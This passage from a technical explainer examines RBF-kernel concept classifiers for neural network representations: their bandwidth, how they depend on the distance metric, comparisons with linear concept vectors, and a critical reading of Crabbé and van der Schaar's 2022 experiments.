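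In the square, ‖w‖² is 4 × 1.338² × 0.748, or about 5.35, so the norm is about 2.31. The similarity between the new photograph and the tiger is 0.975, so their outputs can differ by at most 2.31 × 0.22, or 0.51. Since the tiger's output is 1, the photograph's must be at least 0.49, and we can work this out without adding up the other similarities. To reach the boundary, the output has to fall by 1, which requires a similarity below 0.907 and hence a distance of at least 0.44. No point within about 0.44 of a training example can therefore be on the other side of the boundary. This bound is loose, because the boundary runs along the axes, which are 1 unit from each corner.

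The bound barely constrains the outputs at long distances. The square root never exceeds 1.41, however far apart the points are, so the outputs may differ by up to 3.27. Going from 1 to −1 requires a difference of only 2, so the classifier can be positive at the tiger, negative at the lion and positive again at the zebra.

By the same inequality, fitting unsmooth labels requires a large norm. Suppose an unstriped animal is at (0.9, 1), just 0.1 from the tiger. A classifier that gives 1 at the tiger and −1 at the unstriped animal changes by 2 over that distance, so its norm must be at least 20, and ½‖w‖² at least 200. The four-corner classifier has a ½‖w‖² of only 2.7, but it misses the new animal's target by 1.96, for a total of 4.6 when C = 1. Meeting all five targets in full could give a lower total only if C is above about 100.

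Training thus balances the norm against errors. The term ½‖w‖² penalises different outputs for nearby points, and the term C·Σξᵢ penalises examples on the wrong side of the border. These terms roughly correspond to the agreement and majority requirements of Assumption 2.1, but the norm penalises sharp changes everywhere, while the assumption allows the border to take any shape in empty space. Another difference is that the margin keeps the border away only from the labelled examples. Unlabelled photographs have no effect on training, so the border may run straight through a dense cluster of them.

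Hofmann and colleagues also explain what the norm penalizes by breaking the output function into waves of different lengths. The norm penalizes each wave in inverse proportion to how much of it the Gaussian kernel contains, and the kernel contains very little of the short waves. With γ = 0.5, a wave that repeats every 2 units adds about 40 times as much to ‖w‖² as a wave of the same height that repeats every 4 units. A wave that repeats every unit adds about 100 million times as much as the 4-unit wave. The concept "odd number of stripes" needs a wave that repeats every two stripes, so a classifier whose bandwidth covers many stripes has practically no chance of learning it, even though the layer represents the number exactly.

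### Choosing the bandwidth

The value of γ determines how near two points must be to count as close, and therefore which concepts the classifier can treat as smooth. The documentation page *RBF SVM parameters* for the software library scikit-learn describes γ as the inverse of the radius over which a support vector has influence.

When γ is very large, the classifier memorizes the training examples. At γ = 50, a photograph half a unit from the tiger has a similarity of 0.000004 to it, and the output there is close to zero. Keerthi and Lin (2003), in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, worked out what happens in the limit as γ grows when one class has more training examples than the other. The classifier gets every training example right, but it assigns only a tiny region around each example of the smaller class to that class, and the rest of the space to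 the larger class. This happens whenever C is at least the larger class's share of the examples, so scikit-learn's default of 1 is always enough. With a smaller C, the classifier assigns the whole space to the larger class.

Once every pair of examples has a similarity near zero, the hard-margin weights are all close to 1 for equal-sized classes, and ‖w‖² is close to the number of examples whatever their labels are. The norm therefore gives no protection at this extreme, because random labels produce about the same value as real ones. This corresponds to the earlier result that any labelling of a finite set is smooth at a small enough scale. Ikeda (2006), in *Effects of Kernel Function on Nu Support Vector Machines in Extreme Cases*, reached a related conclusion for a variant of the method. When the examples are nearly at right angles to each other in the feature space, the solution is close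 to their centre of gravity, so the support vector classifier loses the reweighting that distinguishes it from a Parzen window.

When γ is very small, the rule is nearly linear. The kernel is approximately 1 − γ·(squared distance), so the density is approximately γ·(average squared distance from h to the negatives − average squared distance from h to the positives). The squared length of h appears in both averages and cancels, leaving a linear function of h whose direction is the mean of the positives minus the mean of the negatives.

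In the original square both means are at the origin, so the linear part vanishes. The remainder still has the right sign, but at γ = 0.01 it is less than 0.001 at the corners, so even a slight asymmetry outweighs it. With the extra tiger and cow, the mean of the positives is (0.4, 0.4) and the mean of the negatives is (0.4, −0.4), so the linear direction points straight up. As a result, at γ = 0.01 the Parzen window classifier separates cats from hoofed animals, misclassifying the lion as striped and the zebra as unstriped. At γ = 0.5 it classifies all six animals correctly.

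A support vector classifier can do better at long bandwidths if its penalty, C, allows large weights. Keerthi and Lin proved that the classifier approaches an ordinary linear support vector machine as γ shrinks, provided C grows in proportion to 1/γ. If C stays fixed, the classifier underfits and eventually assigns the whole space to the larger class. If the classes are the same size, as in Crabbé and van der Schaar's sets, the weights all reach C and the direction is again the difference between the means.

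A thorough search over both C and γ therefore makes a separate linear support vector machine unnecessary. Keerthi and Lin also used the result to shorten the search from the 441 settings in a full grid to 54. They first found the best penalty for a linear machine, then varied γ and C together along the line where the RBF classifier approaches that machine. On most of ten standard data sets, the test errors were about the same as with the full grid, though on one the error rose from 11.3% to 12.5%.

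### Settings in the 2022 experiments

Crabbé and van der Schaar used scikit-learn's default γ and C in their main experiments rather than tuning them. The defaults set C to 1 and calculate γ from the number of coordinates and their variance, so rescaling the representation changes γ. The formulas in their appendix put no upper limit on the weights, so they describe the hard-margin version rather than the soft-margin version used in the experiments.

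They checked whether the default settings limited accuracy. For the bird concepts, they used an automatic search to choose the kernel, its width and the error penalty separately for each concept, judging each setting by its accuracy on validation examples. On the last hidden layer of Inception v3, the tuned classifiers averaged 93%, the same as the untuned ones. This suggests that the defaults work well for these concepts at that layer, but other layers, networks or concepts may be more sensitive to the settings.

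They recommend choosing a kernel by fitting several and comparing them on validation data, as they did on MNIST. The Matérn kernel's perfect training score on MNIST looks like a mild form of the memorization that a short bandwidth causes, although a different bandwidth might have improved its performance on new images.

They chose 200 examples of each kind by varying the number on MNIST, with ten repeats at each size, and seeing where accuracy levelled off. They recommend collecting examples until accuracy stabilizes, so 200 is not a fixed requirement. For a small experiment on film reviews, they used only 90 sentences of each kind.

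A classifier can change with the choice of negatives even when its accuracy is stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a concept vector changes when the user draws a new random set of negatives. Its variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so halving the typical fluctuation takes four times as many examples. They report broadly similar trends for the kernel classifiers of the 2022 method, measuring the variation in the feature space. Two users with 200 negatives each may therefore get equally accurate classifiers that disagree about individual photographs near the border. Their theory assumes a fixed set of positives and a growing number of negatives, but Crabbé and van der Schaar used equal numbers of each, so the exact rate may not carry over.

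### Local concept directions

A curved boundary has no single concept activation vector, but the density has a gradient at every point, which is the direction in which it rises fastest. Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed this gradient as a local concept activation vector. For the Gaussian kernel it is

∇ρ(h) = (2γ/N) · [Σ κ(h, p)(p − h) − Σ κ(h, n)(n − h)].

Each positive example contributes a vector pointing from h towards that example, and each negative example contributes one pointing from h away from that example. The similarities determine how much weight each vector gets.

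At the photograph at (0.8, 0.9), the gradient is about (0.23, 0.16), which points up and to the right. At the mirror-image point (−0.8, −0.9), close to the zebra, it is (−0.23, −0.16). The "more striped" direction therefore reverses between a tiger and a zebra, which a linear classifier cannot express. At the origin the gradient is zero, so there is no concept direction. With a linear kernel, where κ(h, h′) is h·h′, the gradient is the same everywhere and equals the difference between the class means, which some researchers already use as a concept activation vector.

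The local direction ∇ρ can replace the CAV in Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test, which then depends on the sign of the dot product of ∇ρ and the gradient of the class score.

However, higher density does not always mean more of the concept. In the square, the density peaks at about (1.2, 1.2), slightly beyond the tiger, because the lion and the cow shift the peak outwards. Past the peak, the gradient points back, so at (2, 2) it points towards the tiger. If distance from the origin reflected how bold the stripes are, the "more striped" direction for an animal with exceptionally bold stripes would lead to fainter ones. The gradient points to where the user's positive examples outnumber the negative ones, which matches the strength of the concept only within the range that the examples cover.

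Crabbé and van der Schaar also used the density to find which parts of an input matter for a concept, such as which pixels make a photograph count as striped. They applied Integrated Gradients to the density, which adds up gradients along a straight path from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. The support vector classifier's yes-or-no output is unsuitable for this because it is flat except for a jump at the boundary.

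Their first implementation used a density built from the support vectors alone, which requires less computation, but the resulting importance scores often vanished. They suggest that the Gaussian kernel decays so fast that an input far from every support vector has almost no density and no gradient. With γ = 0.5, the gradient of a single unweighted Gaussian is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.03 at a distance of 3 and 0.00002 at a distance of 5. Using only support vectors makes large distances more common, and since support vectors tend to lie near the boundary, the inputs most typical of a concept may be the worst affected. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the density at the input minus the density at the baseline, so if both are nearly zero, the scores must cancel or be tiny.

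The remedy was to return to the full density, using at most 250 examples of each kind to limit computation, and to tune the kernel width over 1,000 trials so that the sign of the density accurately separated positives from negatives. If the trials measure accuracy on the same examples that make up the density, a very narrow kernel will score perfectly, because each example is most similar to itself, but the gradients will vanish again. Accuracy should therefore be measured on examples left out of the density.

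The demonstration code that Crabbé published with the paper fits the support vector classifier before it tunes the kernel width. The concept activation region and the density can therefore have different bandwidths, as well as different weights. A photograph may lie inside the region and still have a negative density, in which case the pixel scores explain a different classification from the one the classifier made.

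## Does the answer depend on how distance is measured?

The answer does depend on how distance is measured, because an RBF classifier uses only the distances between representations. Changing those distances can change which inputs it classifies as striped. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that rotating, reflecting or shifting the representation space makes no difference, because these transformations preserve every distance. Stretching a single coordinate changes distances, so it can change a tiger's classification from "striped" to "unstriped" without changing the network's predictions. Anyone who claims that a concept is smooth therefore has to specify how distance is measured as well as a scale.

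### Rotations and shifts

A transformation τ of the representation space is an isometry if τ(h₁) and τ(h₂) are always as far apart as h₁ and h₂. In ordinary Euclidean space, the isometries are rotations, reflections, shifts and their combinations. Suppose we apply one to every representation and undo it before the rest of the network, so that g becomes τ∘g and l becomes l∘τ⁻¹. The network still computes the same function. Crabbé and van der Schaar showed that a classifier with a fixed radial kernel also gives the same answers:

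1. A radial kernel depends only on distance, so τ(h₁) and τ(h₂) are exactly as similar as h₁ and h₂.
2. The concept density is a sum of similarities, so it has the same value for every input.
3. The training objective of the support vector classifier contains the examples only through their similarities, and its constraints on the weights do not mention the representations at all. The optimization problem is therefore the same, and so are the weights that solve it.
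4. The bias follows from the weights and the similarities between examples, so it does not change either.

For example, rotating the square of striped animals by 45 degrees moves the tiger from (1, 1) to (0, 1.41) and the new photograph from (0.8, 0.9) to (−0.07, 1.20). The squared distance between them is still 0.05, and the density at the photograph is still 0.325. The pixel importance scores stay the same too, because the density is the same function of the input image.

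A linear support vector machine is also unaffected by rotations and shifts, so this property is not a reason to prefer an RBF classifier to a linear one. Rotations do not change dot products, and the terms that a shift adds to the objective cancel because the weights of the positive and negative examples have equal sums.

### The default bandwidth

The theorem assumes that the kernel stays the same, but scikit-learn's default setting, which Crabbé and van der Schaar used, recalculates γ from the data:

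γ = 1 / (d × variance of all entries).

Here d is the number of coordinates, and the variance is computed over all the entries of all the representations, pooled into one list. For the two points (2, 0) and (0, 2), the entries are 2, 0, 0 and 2, with variance 1, so γ is 0.5. A 45-degree rotation moves the points to (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). The variance of the entries is now 1.5, and γ is 1/3. The points are as far apart as before, but their similarity rises from 0.018 to 0.070.

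To see why, we can split the denominator into two parts:

d × variance of all entries = (sum of the coordinates' own variances) + (sum of the squared differences between each coordinate's mean and the overall mean).

An isometry never changes the first part, but it can change the second. In the example, the first part stays at 2 while the second rises from 0 to 1. A shift can have a larger effect. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of both original points lowers γ to 1/52 and raises their similarity to 0.86.

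Subtracting each coordinate's mean from all the representations before fitting solves the problem, because it makes the second part zero. New inputs need the same subtraction. After this subtraction, the default γ has an advantage over a fixed one, because multiplying every coordinate by 10 divides the default γ by 100 and leaves all the similarities unchanged.

The algorithm in the 2022 paper does not centre the representations before passing them to the classifier, so the theorem does not strictly cover the paper's experiments. This probably mattered little for the bird concepts, where tuning the bandwidth did not improve accuracy.

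### Stretching an irrelevant coordinate

A transformation doesn't have to preserve distances for the network to be able to undo it. For any invertible matrix A,

f = (l∘A⁻¹)∘(A∘g),

so we can multiply every representation by A without changing a single prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar defended invariance to isometries partly on the grounds that the transformed model is the same model. That argument applies equally to every invertible A, and no classifier with a fixed radial kernel is invariant to all of them.

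An invertible linear map A does preserve linear separability. If w·h + b separates the examples, we can replace w with w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, where ᵀ means the transpose. Then w′·(Ah) = w·h, so every example keeps the same score. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that such maps also preserve convexity.

Representations that are close together may not stay close after A is applied. Suppose each animal's representation has a third coordinate for background brightness, which is 0.3 for the tiger and the cow and 0 for the lion and the zebra. Brightness doesn't predict stripes, since each level has one striped and one unstriped animal. A new photograph of a tiger is at (0.8, 0.9, 0), and A multiplies the brightness by 10. With γ = 0.5, A changes the animals' similarities to the photograph as follows.

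| Example | Striped? | Squared distance before | Similarity before | Squared distance after | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | yes | 0.14 | 0.932 | 9.05 | 0.011 |
| zebra | yes | 6.85 | 0.033 | 6.85 | 0.033 |
| cow | no | 3.74 | 0.154 | 12.65 | 0.002 |
| lion | no | 3.25 | 0.197 | 3.25 | 0.197 |

The density at the photograph falls from 0.31 to −0.08. The lion is now the closest example, so the Parzen window classifier classifies the tiger as unstriped. The support vector classifier makes the same mistake because the four examples still have equal weights by symmetry.

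Changing γ cannot correct this. The squared distances to the two striped animals add up to 15.9, and so do those to the two unstriped ones, but the squared distances to the unstriped pair differ more from each other. Because the exponential function is convex, the unstriped pair has the larger total similarity for every γ. More examples would help if they included tigers with dark backgrounds.

Stretching the space can also make a concept smooth. In the earlier example of birds that vary along 100 independent directions, "large" was linearly separable but not smooth at any useful scale. If we multiply the size coordinate by 100, distances depend mostly on size, and most birds' nearest neighbours are about the same size as the bird itself. Someone who uses the concept labels to choose the metric can therefore produce much of the smoothness they then report, so it is safer to choose the metric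 before looking at the labels.

This problem also affects linear methods to some extent. A separating hyperplane still exists after the stretch, but training may choose a different one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the usual penalty on weight size is invariant only to isometries.

Rescaling a coordinate can even reverse the result of Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test. Suppose the concept vector is (1, 1) and the gradient of the class score is (1, −0.5). Their dot product is 0.5, so the concept appears to favour the class. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold divides the first entry of both vectors by 10. The dot product becomes −0.49, and the concept now appears to count against the class. A concept vector calculated as the difference between the class means avoids this, because its first entry is multiplied by 10 while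 the gradient's is divided by 10, which leaves the dot product unchanged.

### Is the network's own geometry special?

Many networks can undergo this kind of stretch. A ReLU unit, the most common kind of artificial neuron, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activation grows tenfold and the network's output stays the same. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every input even though "striped" is smooth in one and not in the other.

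Yao and colleagues argue that if a quantity differs between two networks that compute the same function, it is a property of the weights and not of the function. How much the weights can change without changing the function depends on the layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention takes dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. In standard attention, we can multiply all the keys in an attention head by any invertible matrix and keep the dot products the same by multiplying the queries by its inverse transpose. Distances between keys are therefore largely arbitrary. The same change has no effect on the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to.

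Linear properties are more stable than smoothness across models with the same output probabilities. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "all-or-none" theorem: under certain conditions, if one of these models has a linear property, they all do. The ReLU example shows that no equally general theorem can hold for smoothness.

One could reply that training produces one set of weights, so the distances in that network are facts about it, even if other networks could have computed the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this but say that anyone generalizing beyond one training run must show that the geometry is stable across runs. The reply seems sufficient for Crabbé and van der Schaar's purpose of explaining a given network.

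The networks in the 2022 experiments were trained with weight decay, which also discourages extreme stretches because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights each have a sum of squares of 1, the tenfold stretch raises the total from 2 to about 100. However, the penalty doesn't depend on stripes, so the scaling it favours may not be good for finding them.

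### When a few coordinates dominate

In some language models, distances depend almost entirely on a few coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied four transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet) whose representations have 768 coordinates. They measured the distances between randomly chosen pairs of words, deleted the coordinates with the highest variance, and checked how much of the variation in the original distances the remaining coordinates explained. In the ninth layer of GPT-2, deleting one coordinate made little difference, but after they deleted three, the other 765 explained only 0.2% of the variation.

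The effect varies sharply between layers. Two layers later, deleting three coordinates from GPT-2 still left 97% explained. In BERT, deleting one coordinate left 43% explained in layer 11 and 99% in layer 12. A user therefore has to check the particular layer, which requires only the variances of its coordinates. The four models date from 2018 and 2019, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

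Timkey and van Schijndel used the name "rogue dimensions" for coordinates that dominate cosine similarity but matter much less for the model's behaviour. When they set these coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted word probabilities hardly changed. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Many rogue dimensions responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text, so two words could appear close for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

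One such coordinate can make an RBF classifier nearly insensitive to the rest. The Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per coordinate, and the default γ is small when the total variance is large. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Without centring, that mean pushes the default γ below 1/32,000. The other 767 coordinates together then lower the similarity of two typical words by less than 3%, so a concept that depends on them has almost no effect on the kernel. Centring removes the effect of the mean, but the coordinate's variance may still dominate.

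### Standardizing and whitening

The simplest correction is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This exactly reverses the stretch in the brightness example. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardizing brought the models' word similarities closer to human judgements in almost every layer. The final layers, which had seemed poor at representing meaning, then did about as well as the middle ones. This supports standardizing before fitting an RBF classifier to a language model's representations, although they tested word similarity, not concept classification.

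Standardizing depends on the axes, so it does not reverse a matrix A that mixes coordinates. Whitening does. It transforms the representations so that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The squared distance between two whitened representations is

(h − h′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − h′),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the original representations. If we multiply the representations by A, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and A cancels out of the formula. The table shows which changes leave an RBF classifier's answers the same.

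| Preparation and bandwidth | Shift | Rotation | Rescaling all coordinates equally | Stretching one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, fixed γ | same | same | changes | changes |
| None, default γ | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Centring, default γ | same | same | same | changes |
| Standardizing, default γ | same | changes | same | same |
| Whitening, default γ | same | same | same | same |

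Whitening fails completely if we estimate Σ from too few examples. The last hidden layer of Inception v3 has 2,048 coordinates, and a typical concept in the 2022 experiments had 400 examples. If those 400 representations are linearly independent, some invertible matrix swaps any two of them and leaves the other 398 in place. Any distance that we calculate only from the examples, and that invertible matrices don't change, must be the same after the swap, so all 400 examples are equally far from one another, whatever their labels. Yao and colleagues cite a related result by Kornblith and colleagues, who showed that similarity measures with this much invariance cannot distinguish between two networks when there are no more inputs than coordinates.

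The covariance should therefore be estimated from many more inputs than the representation has coordinates. These inputs don't need concept labels, so they are often easy to obtain. Even then, whitening gives every direction equal influence on the distance, including directions in which the representations barely vary and which may contain mostly noise.

### Distances based on the output

Another approach is to count two representations as close if they lead to similar outputs from the rest of the network. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) developed a version of this for the last layer of a language model. The model has an output vector u(y) for each word y, and the probability that y comes next, given a representation h, is proportional to exp(h·u(y)). Multiplying the output vectors by an invertible matrix and the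 representations by its inverse transpose leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so Park and colleagues concluded that it does not single out any inner product, and hence any set of angles and distances, as the right one.

They proposed choosing an inner product on the basis of meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. To estimate it, they assumed that the values of two separable concepts are unrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. The result amounts to whitening the output vectors by their covariance across the vocabulary, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains.

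For the representations themselves, the matching squared distance is

(h − h′)ᵀ Cov(u) (h − h′),

the form that *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses. It has a simple meaning. Replacing h with h′ changes the score h·u(y) of every word, and the distance is the standard deviation of those changes across the vocabulary. No invertible matrix can affect it, because the scores themselves do not change.

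This distance solves the brightness problem. In the animal network, the output vectors are the corners of the square, and their covariance is the identity matrix. The output layer ignores brightness, so brightness adds nothing to the distance, and the new photograph's similarity to the tiger is 0.975 with or without the stretch.

The disadvantage is that the distance omits any information the output layer doesn't use. If a network encoded stripes in a coordinate that had no effect on its predictions, an output-based distance couldn't detect them. The limitation is severe for classifiers with few classes, because the covariance of K output vectors covers at most K − 1 directions. With 200 bird species, that is 199 of Inception's 2,048 dimensions. Raw or whitened distances are better for testing whether a layer contains a concept, and output-based distances are better for testing whether the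 network responds similarly to inputs that share the concept.

The evidence for the causal inner product is mixed. Park and colleagues reported that it respected the structure of concepts in the language model LLaMA-2. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicular directions appear almost everywhere, even where they should not, which would make them weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether the causal geometry helps align representations across languages and found no measurable improvement in 17 models and four language pairs. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a rival inner product based on the representations instead of the output vectors.

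In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that no single inner product is enough for measuring distance, and that two representations should count as close if they produce similar output probabilities. They measure this similarity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

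In the animal network, steps of equal ordinary length can give very different divergences. Moving from the tiger's corner (1, 1) to (3, 3) raises the probability of "tiger" and gives a divergence of 0.70. Another step of the same length, to (5, 5), gives a divergence of only 0.015, because the probability was already close to 1. For small steps, the divergence is half the causal squared distance, except that the covariance weights each output by its current probability instead of equally, so the metric changes from place to place.

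The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two points. In the reverse direction, from (5, 5) to (3, 3), it is 0.0045. Because a Gaussian kernel has to be symmetric, the KL divergence cannot simply replace the squared distance in it. The kernel can instead use, for example, the ordinary distance between the square roots of the output probabilities.

The same idea extends to earlier layers. Yao and colleagues define the squared distance between two keys in an attention head as the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, over the queries that actually occur. This distance has the same form as the causal distance, with queries in place of words. Multiplying the keys by a matrix does not change it as long as the queries are adjusted to compensate.

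Distances based on representations and distances based on outputs may be similar in practice. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared a geometry based on naturally occurring activations with one based on naturally occurring outputs, and found that they resembled each other much more than either resembled ordinary Euclidean geometry. The experiments were on steering, which means changing a network's behaviour by editing its activations. If the result also holds for concept classifiers, the straight-line distance between raw activations used in the 2022 experiments is the hardest of the three measures to justify.

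## How much better have RBF classifiers done than linear ones?

On all three data sets that Crabbé and van der Schaar used in 2022, RBF classifiers recognised concepts more accurately than linear ones. The advantage was large in some layers, but only two percentage points for one network. Most later comparisons on language and image models have found little or no advantage for curved boundaries. The 2022 results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because an input's class often determined which concepts it had.

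### The 2022 experiments

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained one network on each data set and chose concepts that people had already defined for it.

| Data | What the network predicts | Concepts | Dimensions of last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | which of 10 digits | 4 shapes: loop, vertical line, horizontal line, curvature | 5 |
| ECG heartbeats | normal or abnormal | 4 kinds of abnormal heartbeat | 32 |
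| CUB bird photographs | which of 200 species | 112 visual attributes, such as size and wing colour | 2,048 |

For each concept, they drew 200 positive and 200 negative examples from the network's training data and fitted both kinds of classifier at several layers. They then measured accuracy on 100 examples from the test data, half of them positive. For the digits and heartbeats, they repeated this ten times with fresh samples.

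They described the RBF advantage as substantial and most striking in the deeper layers. They showed most accuracies as box plots and gave averages for only a few. On the last hidden layer of Inception v3, the bird network, the RBF classifiers averaged 93%, with or without tuning. When they repeated the bird experiment on ResNet-50, the RBF classifiers averaged 89% and the linear ones 87%, both plus or minus one point.

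They also tested whether each classifier did better than it would with shuffled labels. All of them passed at the 5% level except some at two earlier layers of Inception, and those also did poorly on new images. For the bird concepts, they used only 25 shuffles each to save computation. With 25 shuffles, a classifier fails if even one shuffled version does as well, because the p-value is then 2/26, or about 0.08.

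The two classifiers differed in how they were trained as well as in the shape of their boundaries. The RBF classifier was a support vector machine, while the linear one was trained with stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps and can stop short of the best solution. The paper describes experiments with tuning the RBF classifiers but reports no similar search for the linear ones. Running the same support vector software with a linear kernel would have isolated the effect of the boundary's shape.

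Neither of the paper's other two experiments compares RBF and linear classifiers. One used a small network that classifies film reviews as positive or not. An RBF classifier for "contains a positive adjective" got 87% of 60 test sentences right. With so few sentences, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 76% to 93% because of sampling error alone. The negative examples came from a collection of poems, so part of the accuracy may also reflect the difference between poetry and other writing.

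The other experiment used records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer. A network learned to predict which of them died of it, and Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether its last hidden layer encoded the five grades that doctors use to estimate how likely the cancer is to spread. The classifiers used a linear kernel and were 90% to 100% accurate. This is evidence that linear classifiers can work well, at least when a simple rule determines the concept from two of the network's inputs.

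### Does the number of dimensions explain the gap?

Crabbé and van der Schaar explained the gap by the size of the layers. Deeper layers usually have fewer dimensions, which leaves less room for a flat boundary to separate the examples. They cited a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, which counts how many ways of labelling N points a hyperplane can separate. If no hyperplane passes through more than d of the points, the number in d dimensions is

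2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 2^N labellings in total.

For 400 examples, a hyperplane can separate every labelling if there are at least 399 dimensions, exactly half of them if there are 199, and practically none if there are 32. The last hidden layer of Inception has 2,048 dimensions, so even random labels would be linearly separable there. Cover's theorem therefore cannot explain any gap between RBF and linear classifiers at that layer. The theorem does not address accuracy on new images, which is what matters there.

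The explanation is more plausible for MNIST, where the last hidden layer has only 5 dimensions. The 400 images are not scattered at random, however. A network that recognises digits well will gather them into about ten clusters, one for each digit, so the relevant points are the ten cluster centres. The formula then gives

2 · (1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 + 126) = 764

out of 1,024 labellings. If we pick a group of digits at random, there is about a one in four chance that no hyperplane separates it from the others, even if every cluster is perfectly tight. An RBF classifier with a short enough bandwidth can separate all 1,024. But few networks in practical use have a layer with only 5 dimensions, so the MNIST gap may not tell us much about them.

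The heartbeat data set has five classes, including normal beats, and a linear classifier can separate five points in 32 dimensions under any labelling. If each class formed one tight cluster, a linear classifier could therefore pick out any of them. The gap between the RBF and linear classifiers on this data set suggests that the clusters overlap or that some classes form several clusters, unless it comes from how the linear classifier was fitted.

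### Recognising the class instead of the concept

Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that go with particular classes, so that the networks could reasonably be expected to use them. In MNIST, the digit alone determines the concept label, so every 2 counts as having a loop, however the writer drew it. The digits with a loop are 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9, and those with a vertical line are 1, 4 and 7. "Curvature" applies to all the digits without a vertical line, so "curvature" and "vertical line" are the same classification problem with the labels swapped.

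This makes the high accuracy hard to interpret. If the layer has ten tight clusters, an RBF classifier will succeed on any group of digits. One such group is the digits whose English names contain the letter "e", which is every digit except 2, 4 and 6. This concept would be smooth, and an RBF classifier would recognise it on new images, even though the network was never trained on the written names. So success with "loop" shows that the network can tell digits apart, but not that it represents loops.

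The shuffling test does not rule this out, because it assigns labels to individual images at random, which breaks the link between label and digit. Ruling it out requires a comparison with control concepts made from arbitrary groups of whole classes.

The bird result could also come mostly from recognising species. Suppose 100 of the 200 species have a concept. The 200 positive examples then include an average of two birds from each of those species, and by chance about 13% of those species have none. A classifier that recognised every species among its examples, and was right half the time on the others, would score 93%. If only 40 species have the concept, the same calculation gives about 93%.

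The match with the reported 93% is partly luck, because no network recognises every bird in a test set, and a species missing from the examples will often resemble an included species with the same attribute. But the calculation shows that a classifier could reach this accuracy without any information about wing colour beyond what the species implies. Testing on species left out of the concept examples would show how much additional information about wing colour there is.

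Other findings in the paper fit the same explanation. Accuracy seemed to rise with depth, which Crabbé and van der Schaar noted is also true of classifiers for the classes themselves. They found that pixels' importance scores for "loop" and "curvature" were correlated (r = .71), and concluded that the scores capture meaningful associations. But all five digits with a loop also count as curved, so the scores would be correlated even if the network had only learned to recognise digits. They also compared their concepts with five that a "self-explaining" network had learned by itself. One of the five had a correlation of .71 with "vertical line" and −.69 with "curvature", as one would expect when the two labels are opposites.

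The heartbeats are the best evidence against this explanation. That network learned only to tell normal from abnormal, so its output does not show which kind of abnormality is present. To the extent that the negative examples included other abnormal heartbeats, a concept classifier needed information that the classes do not supply. However, some kinds of abnormality were very rare, so Crabbé and van der Schaar added artificial training examples made by blending similar real ones. The blending gives the training examples more neighbours with the same label than real heartbeats have, which favours a classifier based on distance.

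Assumption 2.1 counts any smooth concept as encoded. This is consistent with the reply that a network that sorts birds by species really does encode wing colour, since species determines wing colour. But the assumption also implies that a digit network encodes "the name contains an e", which few people would accept as an explanation of how the network works.

### TCAR and TCAV scores

Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared how well the two methods link concepts to classes. Their TCAR score for a class and a concept is

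(number of inputs of the class that lie in the concept activation region) / (number of inputs of the class).

If 90 out of 100 zebra photographs fall in the "striped" region, the score is 0.9. The linear counterpart is the TCAV score from Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test, which is the share of inputs in the class for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class probability. Crabbé and van der Schaar computed both scores for every pair of class and concept, and correlated each with the share of inputs in the class that human annotators labeled as showing the concept.

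| Data | Pairs of class and concept | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 1.00 | .60 |
| ECG | 8 | .99 | .74 |
| CUB | 22,400 | .86 | .52 |

The two scores measure different things, so this isn't a clear win for the RBF classifier. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) describes TCAV as measuring the sensitivity of a class score along a concept direction, and the 2022 method as studying associations between concepts and classes. Suppose 30% of zebra photographs show grass. An accurate TCAR score for "grass" is 0.3. If a step towards "grass" makes "zebra" slightly more probable for every photograph, the TCAV score is 1, which is also correct because TCAV measures sensitivity. Human annotations of which photographs show grass can test only the TCAR score.

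The difference is easiest to see when the layer leads straight to a softmax. If p_k is the probability of class k, α_k its weight vector and v the concept vector, the probability of class k changes along v at the rate

p_k · (α_k·v − Σ p_j α_j·v),

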